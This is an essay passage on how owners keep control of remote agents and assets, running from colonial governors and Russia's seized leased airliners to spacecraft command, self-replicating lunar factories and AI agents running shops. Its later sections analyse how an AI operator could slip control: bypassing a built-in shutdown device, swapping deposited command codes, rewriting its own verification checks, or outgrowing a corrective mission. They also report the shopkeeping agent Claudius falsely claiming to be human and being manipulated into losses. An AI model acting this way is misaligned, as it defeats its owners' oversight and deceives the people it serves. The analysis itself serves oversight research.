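Hill's main example of misconduct is Sir Bartle Frere, the British governor at the Cape, in what is now South Africa. By Hill's account, Frere and another official, Sir Theophilus Shepstone, falsely reported that the Zulu king was about to attack the neighbouring colony of Natal. The war that began in January 1879 killed thousands of Zulus and many British soldiers, and cost the British government £4.9 million. Frere may have been responding to colonists who hoped for cheap land, in which case the people best placed to watch him were encouraging him.

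The telegraph had reached only part of the way to Cape Town, and ships carried messages the rest of the way. Newspapers sometimes got the news first. On 16 December 1878, a member of Parliament asked the Colonial Secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, about a Reuters report that Frere had sent the Zulu king an ultimatum (Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament). On 14 March 1879, another member wanted the government to make arrangements at Madeira and St Vincent, islands on the route, so that it could get war news as reliably as some newspapers did (Hansard). On 23 July, Hicks Beach read out a telegram from Frere and said he had just received it (Hansard). It was dated 8 July, so it had taken about 15 days.

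That was about a third of the time the mail ship had needed in 1857. Hill accepts that better communication alone would not have prevented the war. A cable could carry a false report as quickly as a true one, and the government in London would still have needed a source other than Frere on what the Zulu king was doing.

Telegraph links seem to have reduced unauthorised conquest. Anderson's *Push and Pull on the Periphery* compiles data on 258 territorial expansions by great powers between 1816 and 2014, including whether each territory was connected to the global telegraph network. Nearly a quarter of the expansions were inadvertent, meaning that people on the periphery acted without orders from the capital. Inadvertent expansions were significantly more likely in places without a connection. Those places were probably harder to control for other reasons too, so the telegraph may not explain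 the whole difference. Still, these data record what agents did, for which salaries are a poor proxy.

Historians have often described the change in stronger terms. Daniel Headrick writes that Britain built its network to communicate with and control its colonies. Fletcher (2012), in the dissertation *Communicating Empire*, sums up the usual view that governments had once controlled events after the fact and the telegraph let them act in advance. Fletcher set out to measure how much the telegraph changed the administration of Ceylon. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* follows three British envoys who served in Japan at various times between 1859 and 1900, and similarly questions whether having a new technology is enough to change how people work.

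One reason for doubt is that the telegraph also gave governors more power over their own territories. In 1854 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general of India, was delighted that a line between Calcutta and Bombay let his government do in a day what had taken a month. London had no satisfactory line to India until 1870, so for about sixteen years the telegraph helped the governor-general control India without giving London the same control over him. An AI operator on an asteroid would have a similar advantage, because it could reach its own machines almost instantly while its owner waited for a reply.

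## Aircraft and spacecraft that their owners could not reach

In March 2022, Western leasing companies could track their airliners in Russia and telephone the airlines that flew them. One executive went to Moscow to ask for his company's planes in person. The companies had clear title and got news much faster than the Colonial Office ever did, but most of the planes stayed in Russia.

### How Russia kept the airliners

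Russian airlines had 515 leased planes when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). Under such a lease, the lessor keeps title while the airline has possession and operational control. The European Union banned supplying Russia with aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance, and the lessors demanded their planes back.

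This could work only if Russians cooperated, and AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, did not expect them to. Four weeks before the invasion, its chief executive warned the Irish foreign minister that under sanctions "Russia would never give the aircraft back and won't pay". Mr Justice Butcher quoted the message in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), his judgment in London's High Court on the lessors' insurance claims.

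On 26 February the Russian government told Aeroflot, the state-controlled airline, to keep its leased planes. On 3 March the aviation regulator told airlines not to ground planes solely because their certificates of airworthiness had been suspended. The next day, some of its regional offices proposed that airlines re-register the planes in Russia and get Russian certificates. On 10 March the government banned the export of aircraft without permission, and on 14 March a new law opened the Russian register to leased planes. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once.

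AerCap ended its leases and got the foreign registries to confirm that the planes' certificates were suspended, which was close to cancelling a key by radio. The suspensions helped when AerCap asked an airport outside Russia to ground a plane. They had no effect inside Russia, because a certificate only gives permission to fly and the Russian regulator could issue another.

Some airlines wanted to return planes to their owners. AirBridgeCargo, a freight airline that could not switch to domestic routes, applied in May 2022 to export its whole fleet of 18. Three of the planes belonged to Irish companies owned by the head of the airline's group. The government did not give permission, and a manager told one lessor that the government wanted something in return. The loyalty condition does not cover this case, because it applies only to an operator that chooses to defect. Here the operator was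 willing to obey, but a government that could use force locally would not let it. The owner of an asteroid factory might face the same problem if another country's machines were working nearby.

### Getting a plane back

Recovery depended mostly on where the plane was. AerCap recovered 18 planes from three airlines with Turkish connections. Most of the planes were already outside Russia when the invasion began, and the airlines cooperated in returning all but one. Azur Air, one of the airlines, flew a plane to Egypt and promised to "pull some of the circuit plugs" so that AerCap could have it grounded there. But Russia put pressure on Egypt, and AerCap got the plane only after its representatives met an Egyptian minister in October.

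An Aeroflot plane landed in Sri Lanka on 2 June 2022, and AerCap obtained a court order for its arrest the same day. Russia threatened Sri Lanka's oil and gas supplies, and Aeroflot announced that it would stop flying there. The authorities released the plane on 6 June.

An executive from the lessor Dubai Aerospace Enterprise went to Moscow to meet the airline Nordwind. Nordwind's representative later phoned him to say that two planes were on their way to Mexico City, and the lessor repossessed one of them there that day. Russia itself has let only four planes go back to lessors since 9 March 2022. Two had been grounded for years, and the other two belonged to a Chinese group.

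The lessors also had rights under the Cape Town Convention of 2001, which Russia had joined and which lets a lessor repossess and export an aircraft if the customer defaults. War-risk insurers argued that someone could have used the convention to challenge the export ban in a Russian court. The judge found this unrealistic. He thought that no airline was likely to bring such a case and that Russian judges would either have censored themselves or come under political pressure.

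Withholding spare parts did not bring the planes back either. Several airlines flew their aircraft more in 2022 than before, and the government paid 100 billion roubles in subsidies to airlines that kept up their passenger traffic. The 27 leading airlines made a record combined profit that year. The embargo may have done more damage since, but it took effect too slowly to change anyone's actions in the critical weeks.

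### What the lessors received instead

The London trial covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines with an insured value of over $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's summary. The lessors' "all risks" insurers would have to pay if the airlines had decided on their own to keep the planes, and their "war risks" insurers if the government had detained them. The war risks insurers also argued that the planes had not been lost.

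The judge held that a plane was lost once its owner had, more probably than not, been permanently deprived of possession. He dated the loss to 10 March 2022, the day of the export ban, so the war insurers had to pay. He rejected their argument that an owner who can still exercise any benefit of ownership, such as selling the plane, has not been deprived of it. Some lessors had transferred title to their planes in settlements with the Russian side, but in his view this did not show that they had never lost the planes.

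AerCap can recover just over $1 billion under the judgment, about half of what it had sought under its all-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026). On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave Chubb, Fidelis and Lloyd's permission to challenge the ruling. *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*, a note from the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, lists whether there was a "total loss" among the issues.

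The insurers have had trouble recovering what they paid. Corry (2026) reports in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* that Chubb paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis paid it $240 million. In May 2026, the High Court rejected their attempt to recover about $340 million, leaving them to rely on subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid takes over the insured party's claims against others. Lessors are also pursuing claims against the reinsurers behind the airlines' own policies, but the reinsurers argue that Russian law bars direct claims (Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*).

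By 2025, Russian airlines had settled claims on 204 of the 407 planes that remained after seizures, returns and purchases. The other 203 may keep flying for some time, because the Transport Ministry proposed in November 2026 to extend the special rules for leased planes to the end of 2028. The lessors' title was worth a great deal of money in London and to Russians who wanted to buy it, but the lessors could not use it to recover the planes.

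The owner of a space factory could buy similar insurance, but its terms would matter. Most of these lessors' war policies let the insurer withdraw cover for a country on seven days' notice. A few notices took effect on 8 March, two days before the date of loss, so the parties had to argue about whether a loss already under way was still covered. AerCap had been a big enough customer to get a policy without that clause. An operator in space might gradually go out of control over several months, giving an insurer ample time to cancel.

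### The locked harvesters

The lessors in Dublin could not disable an airliner remotely, but some farm machinery can be disabled that way. In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a farm-machinery dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved them about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya (DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022)). Satellite positioning showed where the machines went. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

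The story comes mainly from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman who spoke to CNN, and accounts differ on who locked the machines remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer, though people often credit the manufacturer, John Deere. Another manufacturer, Väderstad of Sweden, also said stolen machines had been locked.

In the loyalty condition, a lock reduces G, the gain from taking the asset. A new harvester was worth about $300,000. If its parts would fetch $60,000, the lock removes four-fifths of the thief's gain, even if he is never caught. No court order could have done that in Chechnya. But the dealer didn't get the harvesters back, and the thieves could still sell them for parts. CNN's source also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock (World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted*). That may have been feasible,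 since some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions. An AI operator on an asteroid would have years to work on a lock, and it would probably know the machine better than any consultant.

### Three spacecraft and what it takes to command them

After launch, an owner can usually reach a spacecraft only by radio. The Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 landed on the Moon in January 1973 and stopped working a few months later. In December 1993 the Russian company that had built it sold the rover and its lander at Sotheby's in New York to Richard Garriott, a video game designer, for $68,500. His title was as strong as the Outer Space Treaty can make it, but nobody could command the rover. In Barzel's terms, he had bought little more than the ability to resell it and to say that he owned it. Scientists still bounce laser beams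 off the rover's reflector, which requires neither a command link nor the owner's help.

Galaxy 15, a communications satellite, stopped responding to commands from its owner, Intelsat, in April 2010. With its transmitter still on, it drifted out of its assigned position towards other companies' satellites, whose signals it could pick up and rebroadcast. Intelsat had working ground stations and the right codes, and it sent well over 100,000 commands without result. It had to warn those companies and move another satellite into the empty position. In December, Galaxy 15 could no longer keep its solar panels pointed at the Sun. Its battery ran flat, its electronics restarted, and it began to accept commands again. Intelsat regained control because the satellite lost power, which an AI operator in charge of its own power supply could prevent.

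NASA launched the probe ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind and later sent it through a comet's tail. The agency stopped operating the probe in 1997 and then removed the equipment it had used to send commands. The probe's radio was still on when the craft came back towards Earth in 2014. Volunteers raised about $160,000 from the public, and NASA signed an agreement that let them take over. They worked out the commands from old documents, fitted a transmitter to the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, and got the probe to respond in May. In July they fired its thrusters to adjust its spin. A longer burn to change its course failed, apparently because the gas that pushed fuel to the thrusters had leaked.

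Commanding a spacecraft therefore takes at least four things, and each of these owners lacked a different combination:

| | Ground station | Codes and command format | Receiver that obeys | Power and propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garriott, Lunokhod 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Intelsat, Galaxy 15 in mid-2010 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NASA, ISEE-3 in early 2014 | No | Only in old documents | Yes | Power, but little useful thrust |
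| Volunteers, ISEE-3 in mid-2014 | Borrowed | Yes | Yes | Power, but little useful thrust |

None of the four depends on legal title. NASA's agreement made the volunteers' work lawful, but a group with the telescope and the documents could probably have commanded the old probe without it. Newer spacecraft generally encrypt or authenticate their commands, so the codes are harder to reconstruct and matter more. Anyone with the codes and a suitable dish can control the machine as its owner would, as long as its software still accepts those codes.

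### Repossessing a satellite

NASA willingly gave the volunteers access, but a borrower who has stopped paying for a satellite may be less cooperative, and the bank can't physically repossess it. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts treaties on private law, tried to solve this problem with its *Space Protocol* (2012), which would extend the Cape Town Convention from aircraft to spacecraft.

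Suppose a bank lends $200 million for a communications satellite. It records its interest in an international registry, so that later buyers and lenders take the satellite subject to the bank's claim. Under Article XIX, the bank and the borrower can also agree to deposit the command codes with a third party. If the borrower defaults, the bank can use the codes to take control of the satellite or sell it to another operator. The borrower may also have assigned its income to the bank, which can then collect the customers' payments without taking control of the satellite. States can choose between two options for handling a borrower's bankruptcy. Under the stricter one, the administrator must hand over control by the end of a fixed waiting period unless it makes up the missed payments and agrees to meet future ones.

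For some court proceedings, the protocol treats a satellite as being in the country that registered it, licensed it or hosts its mission control centre. A judge there can then give orders to people within the court's reach, which is how von der Dunk expects space law to work in any case. The protocol's definition of a space asset includes man-made objects "in space", whether or not anyone launched them. A digger built by machines on the Moon might therefore qualify, if a court accepts that something a machine makes is man-made.

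States kept several ways to block a repossession. They can restrict the deposit of codes, refuse to transfer the operating licence, or decline to enforce a lender's claim on grounds of export control or national security. A lender could therefore have the codes but no right to transmit them. If a satellite provides a registered public service, the lender may also have to wait three to six months before cutting off that service.

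Deposited codes would still have an advantage over the rights that failed in Russia, because a bank with codes in Luxembourg and a ground station in Canada would not need a Russian judge or pilot. The deposit has to stay current, however, since a borrower could change the codes just before defaulting and leave the bank with ones that no longer work. An AI operator might do the same.

The Space Protocol will not enter into force until ten states have joined and it has a working registry. By June 2026 two states had joined, Paraguay and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to UNIDROIT's *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2026). Germany, Saudi Arabia, Burkina Faso and Zimbabwe have signed but not ratified. A group of experts started work in 2026 on a practice guide and promotional events (UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space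 Protocol* (2026)).

The satellite industry opposed the protocol from the start. In a letter carried by SpaceNews, more than 90 operators, manufacturers and financiers wrote that the existing way of financing satellites worked well and that the protocol would add obligations and costs. *Financing satellites legal and commercial challenges part 2*, by the law firm HFW, contrasts this opposition with the wide acceptance of the aircraft protocol. The industry's case was reasonable for large operators, which can borrow against their whole business. A new company whose only asset is one machine on the Moon would have more use for the protocol, but no such companies existed to lobby for it in 2012.

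### Who drives on Mars

People now make fewer of the decisions on Mars, but scientists and engineers on Earth still choose where the Perseverance rover should go. Human planners normally also set its waypoints, the fixed locations where it starts following new instructions, and the rover only steers itself between them.

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to plan drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude chose waypoints from the same images and data that human planners use (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026)). It also wrote the commands for a route of about 400 metres through a field of rocks, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The rover drove on 8 and 10 December, and NASA called these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

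NASA described Perseverance's AI-planned route as made without input from human route planners, which is true of the first draft. Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary of the agency's release, adds that engineers reviewed the plan and made minor edits. They then ran it through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

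The engineers knew enough to reject a bad route, even though their minor edits could look like the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe. They also had time to check, since little is lost when a parked rover waits another day for instructions. Claude planned on Earth, and its commands reached the rover only after people approved them.

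## A self-replicating factory on the Moon

Engineers on Earth checked Perseverance's AI-planned route before the rover drove it. In 1980, a NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory on the Moon that would need far less checking. The factory, called a replicator, would dig its own ore, make its own parts and build copies of itself. The design appears in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), and designers still compare their own with it.

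An owner who loses control of an ordinary mine loses only that mine, but a self-replicating factory can multiply while its owner prepares a response. The more of its own parts the factory can make, the less it needs from Earth.

### The 1980 design

The team started with a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. After landing, the seed would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and haul the soil to the disc's edge. Inside, chemical plants would extract the useful elements, one area would turn them into parts, and another would assemble the parts into machines. The main computer would sit at the centre, partly buried to protect it from radiation. A roof of solar cells would cover the whole disc.

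The roof would weigh 22 tonnes, the paving robots 12 and the computer just over two. The team was much less certain about the chemical plants, which it put at 15 to 76 tonnes. It described all these figures as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle.

The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for one copy, in a "working year". Each working year is two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because solar-powered machines would be idle through the two-week lunar night. If every factory built one copy per working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, or 12,367 if the factories cooperated so that each new one started work sooner. The owner could stop the copying at any stage and switch to making goods. In one plan, each factory builds three copies and then starts production, which gives 40 factories after three generations.

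The team left the human role open. Workers on Earth could steer the machines directly or supervise while the computer handled routine work. The factory could also run entirely by itself. An owner would have the same legal title in each case but very different amounts of operational control.

### Switching it off

The team proposed two ways to stop the copying. The instructions that each factory would pass to its copies could include a limit on the number of generations. People on Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power to one factory, a group of them or all of them. The team thought cutting the power would be comparatively easy, because each factory would get its power from a central plant, whereas every cell in an animal makes its own.

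The same chapter gives reasons to doubt both methods. A factory that repairs itself must examine its parts and work out what they do, so it might find the cut-off and remove it. Building the cut-off into the wiring would help little, because robots that can repair wiring can also change it.

The team called this the "unpluggability problem". It concluded that the simplest machine able to find and bypass a disabling device inside itself would have to, at least, form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. The team did not know whether these abilities would be enough. AI systems now routinely write software, and a self-repairing factory needs to inspect and rebuild itself to do its job. The owner would therefore be relying on the operator never to use these abilities to bypass the disabling device.

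A cut-off is still worth having, because it would stop a factory that had merely malfunctioned. It would also be harder to bypass if it were inside a part the factory could not make.

Freitas and Gilbreath's volume calls it "by no means a foregone conclusion" that people would want ultimate control over such machines, but anyone who had paid for one probably would want it.

### The parts that come from Earth

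A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by kind, that it can make without imports. The 1980 team asked whether a factory could make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that makes chips too slowly for normal growth could still survive an embargo, but it would grow more slowly.

The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished machinery, and found that the last few per cent of closure required the most. Its own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil for full closure. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. But every design the team examined passed 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less, so the team thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5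 to 10%, which engineers call "vitamins".

Electronics are the obvious "vitamins", the parts a factory imports from Earth instead of making. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) explains that semiconductors need pure materials and tolerances of micrometres, and proposes mechanical computers for its asteroid machines instead. Chip-making equipment is also heavy, while chips weigh very little. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists the contents of a 7.7-tonne first set of lunar machines, in which the electronics add up to about 390 kilograms, or 5%.

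The owner can refuse to send the next delivery of imports, which gives it leverage over the factory, much as control of shipping gave the trading companies leverage. The table shows how much a factory would have to import to make one full copy of itself.

| Mass of factory | 5% imported | 0.1% imported | Full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 100 kilograms | Nothing |
| 100,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes | Nothing |

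At 5%, the larger factory would need the payload of about 200 Apollo missions to copy itself. No operator could obtain that in secret, so the owner would have strong leverage. At 0.1%, a rival could supply the smaller factory with a single 100-kilogram package. The owner's leverage could therefore disappear well before full closure. In the loyalty condition, V includes what the deliveries are worth to the operator, which is zero at full closure.

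An embargo also takes time to work. It stops new copies once the factory's stock of chips runs out, but existing machines keep running until their own chips fail. A sensible owner would therefore send chips in small lots and worry if the operator began to order more than it used.

With some designs, the owner gives up this leverage at launch. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, describe a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that would copy about 70% of its own mass from asteroid material. It would carry enough chips, sensors and solar cells from Earth for a fixed number of copies. The 2023 asteroid design similarly packs enough vitamins for 3,000 machines into a single probe. In both cases, the owner knows the maximum number of machines but has no parts left to withhold.

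### Why owners would pay to lose their leverage

Metzger and colleagues propose a gradual route to full closure. The first machines could not copy themselves but would make a second generation, which would be cruder and 2.5 times heavier because the metal would be poor. Later generations would improve. Over about 20 years, Earth would send between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment. The lighter programme would end with 156 tonnes of machinery on the Moon, and the heavier one with up to 40,000 tonnes.

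| Generation | Who runs the machines | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, by remote control or at a lunar outpost | All, inside finished machines |
| 2 | People, by remote control | Nearly all, as finished boxes |
| 3 | People, with experiments in autonomy | 10%, including the chips |
| 4 | The machines, closely supervised | 5% |
| 5 | The machines, loosely supervised | 1% |
| 6 | The machines, almost alone | None |

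The owner would gradually stop steering the machines over the same years that it stopped supplying them. Metzger and colleagues chose this path for economic reasons. In their model, if the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass that Earth must launch grows exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even tiny chips cost too much to send. A manager trying to cut costs would therefore want to eliminate the imports that keep the operator dependent.

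Their scheme also suggests a compromise. They expect lunar industry to be a network of specialised sites, and a single laboratory could make chips for all the other sites. An owner could supervise that laboratory closely, perhaps with people living there, and let the remaining sites run themselves. Launch costs would fall, and the owner could still cut off the supply of chips. But the owner would have to stop the other sites from building a second chip laboratory.

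### Growth during the response delay

If a replicator doubles at a steady rate, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D),

where N₀ is its size at the start and D is the doubling time. The Moon is only three days away, but an owner might easily need two years to agree on a corrective mission, build it and launch it. For a factory that weighs 100 tonnes when it stops obeying, the formula gives these results:

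| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Mass when the mission arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 200 tonnes |
| 1 year | 4 times | 400 tonnes |
| 6 months | 16 times | 1,600 tonnes |
| 1 month | About 17 million times | About 1.7 billion tonnes |

Increasing a mission's capacity adds relatively little time to its deadline. A mission that can disable k factories must arrive within D × log₂(k) of the breach, where D is the doubling time. One that can disable ten factories has 3.3 doubling times to get there, which is more than three years if the number of factories doubles yearly but only 20 months if it doubles every six months. One that can disable a thousand has about ten doubling times.

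The last row of the table is almost certainly impossible for the 1980 design. That factory would need about 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of parts in a working year. At the same energy per tonne, making another 22-tonne roof would use all the power from the existing roof for about two months, even in constant noon sunlight. This assumes solar cells with 15% efficiency, as the team did for another version of the factory. Lighter or more efficient panels would shorten that time, but adding panels would not, because the factory would have to copy those as well.

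Nuclear power would avoid this limit, but almost all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. The Moon has no air to carry heat away, so the factory must radiate nearly all of it into space. Doubling every month would take about 20 megawatts, and a disc 120 metres across would have to be at about 150°C to radiate that much. Doubling every day would require the disc to be above 700°C, which is hot enough to melt aluminium. Separate radiators would spread the heat, but the factory would have to copy them too.

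Materials and space also slow growth. Machines would have to dig and haul about 75 billion tonnes of soil for seventeen million copies of the 1980 factory. Factories in the middle of a growing field run out of fresh ground. If only those at the edge can expand, the total grows roughly with the square of time and no longer doubles at regular intervals. The team thought that good transport routes inside the field could postpone this. About three billion seeds would cover the whole Moon, a number that steady doubling would reach after 32 doubling times.

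Manufacturing speed may be a tighter limit than any of these. A 300-kilogram 3D printer that prints 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time takes about six months to print its own weight, even if it makes nothing else. Casting is faster, but even with optimistic production rates, each set of machines in Metzger and colleagues' model makes at most two more sets a year. A doubling time between six months and two years therefore seems a reasonable guess for a mature factory. An owner who took two years to respond would have a serious but not hopeless problem, facing between two and 16 times as much machinery as it had lost.

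### Factories that only make factories

The 1980 team also saw that a population of factories could stop serving its owner even if none of the factories planned to. Suppose a copying error produces a factory that does nothing but copy itself. Its copies inherit the error, and since they multiply faster than the other factories, their share of the population grows.

Suppose 1,000 factories each send half their output to the owner and use the rest to copy themselves, doubling in number every two years. One faulty factory sends nothing and uses all its output to copy itself, so its line doubles every year. After ten years, its descendants are only 3% of the total, and the owner might not notice them in the accounts. After 20 years, there are about a million of each kind. After 30, if there is still room, the faulty factory's descendants make up 97% of the total.

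Selection could favour subtler traits too. The team expected machines that repaired their relatives and dismantled strangers to spread at the expense of others. It expected the same of machines that faked kinship to get free repairs.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman gave the best-known warning about replicators in 1983, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They were replying to Frank Tipler, who proposed probes that would copy themselves at each star and send the copies on to the next until they had covered the galaxy (quoted in Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes*). Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, summarises the counterargument that within 150 generations there would be about 10^47 probes, which would have consumed the galaxy and would then start consuming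 each other.

That figure assumes nothing stops the copying. Ellery replies that replication can end, since species go extinct, and that engineers can prevent mutations with error-correcting codes and a limit on generations. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) bases such a limit on how telomeres work, the chromosome caps that shorten as cells divide.

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, cites Wiley's comparison between probe replication and cell division. Exploring the galaxy would take about 4 × 10^11 copies, far fewer than the 10^16 or so cell divisions in a human lifetime. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because some of those divisions lead to cancer. Barlow's precautions are more reassuring. Most probes would be unable to reproduce, and every 100 years the nearest colonies would send Earth the question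 "Shall we continue?" If they went 1,000 years without receiving a yes, they would tell all the other colonies to stop building replicators.

Verified copying can catch almost all accidental errors in software. The 1980 design needed about 272 billion bits to describe the factory. If each bit had a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing during copying, about a quarter of the copies would contain an error. To catch these errors, the new factory computes a checksum, a short number derived from the whole program, and starts only if it matches the original's. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error goes unnoticed is around 1 in 10^77, so selection has almost no accidental software errors to act on.

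But a checksum shows only that two programs are the same. If the original program has a fault, every copy will have it too. The check also fails if an operator can rewrite the software that performs it. It doesn't detect a worn gauge that makes each generation of parts slightly worse, a problem Ellery would address with precise measurement and regular calibration. It also doesn't prevent the goals of an AI system from changing if the system goes on learning after the copy is made.

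Exact copying also conflicts with what owners would want from these factories. The 1980 team expected copies to differ from their parents to suit new sites, and Metzger and colleagues want each generation to improve on the last. Someone has to approve those changes. If people on Earth do it, growth has to wait for them, and if the operator does it, the checksum will protect whatever the operator has approved. Barlow warns that a system open to updates from Earth is more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

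### Lunar mining in December 2026

Nobody is close to building such a factory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reviewed lunar mining in December 2026. *Moon Mining* (2026) finds that no technology has yet been demonstrated in an active lunar mining operation, and that a mine would first need power, water and roads.

NASA tested a company's drill on the Moon in March 2025. The drill collected useful data, but the test ended early because the spacecraft carrying it had fallen on its side in a crater. An instrument for analysing soil worked on the same mission. NASA has also successfully tested an electric dust shield on the Moon. On Earth, it has tested solar arrays under space-like conditions and a self-driving digger that can shift soil up to 1,000 times faster than comparable equipment.

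Commercial interest in lunar industry has grown faster than the equipment has developed. GAO reports that one company says it has almost $500 million in binding purchase agreements and government contracts for lunar helium-3, a rare gas used to cool quantum computers, though it has yet to extract any. SpaceX's plans for lunar factories and the American target of a first lunar outpost by 2030 are at a similarly early stage.

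The 1980 team suggested four steps for developing a replicator. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then also make other products, then work from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. Borgue and Hein found in 2020 that existing self-replicating robots still relied on prefabricated parts, which puts them at the first step.

Borgue and Hein also listed the limits of AI among the main obstacles, but AI has since improved faster than the hardware. An AI model has planned a rover's route on Mars, while every machine that has worked on the Moon came from Earth. The AI operating the first lunar mines will therefore probably be able to work without people long before the mines' factories can work without imports. During that period, the owner's best way to control the operator would be to control the supply of spare parts.

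## AI agents already working with little supervision

How much an owner would need that hold over spare parts depends on how the operator behaves when nobody is checking. Much of the evidence so far comes from AI agents running vending machines. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email and a web browser. A few companies now let agents run small businesses. The company has title to the stock and the cash, and the agent decides what to buy and what to charge.

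### Anthropic's shopkeeper

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, had been running a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

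Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's payment before placing an order. Machines opened in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was that Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius still had to ask a person before paying a supplier.

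Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to manage the shopkeeper, Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which Anthropic attributes to both agents running on the same underlying model. An asteroid company that used a second copy of its AI operator as an inspector might have the same problem.

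Customers found Claudius easy to persuade. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted on a name for the new manager, and Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone told them about a 1958 law banning such contracts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal got their machine to give away its entire stock. Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

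### Simulated profits and real losses

Andon Labs also runs simulated shops. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), each task was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. One early model tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account (technews, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, 2026). In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500, has to find its own suppliers, and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year.

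Real shops have been much harder for agents to run than simulated ones. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The company has also begun letting agents invent their own online businesses, which its *Make Me a Million-Bench* tracks. The simulated results below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Luna's results come from a newspaper's account of a visit, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

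| Business | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine, one year from $500 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 on average |
| The same | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 |
| The same | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 |
| The same | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 |
| Shop in San Francisco, first five months | Luna | $100,000 reduced to $60,000 |
| "Santa Picked Up", a real online business | An AI agent | Four sales and a loss of $177 |
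| "Same Day Funeral Programs", likewise | An AI agent | Two sales and a loss of $503 |

By the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit, according to technews, but the shop and the café have to cover high rents and human wages. Luna's sales didn't even cover the cost of running the AI model.

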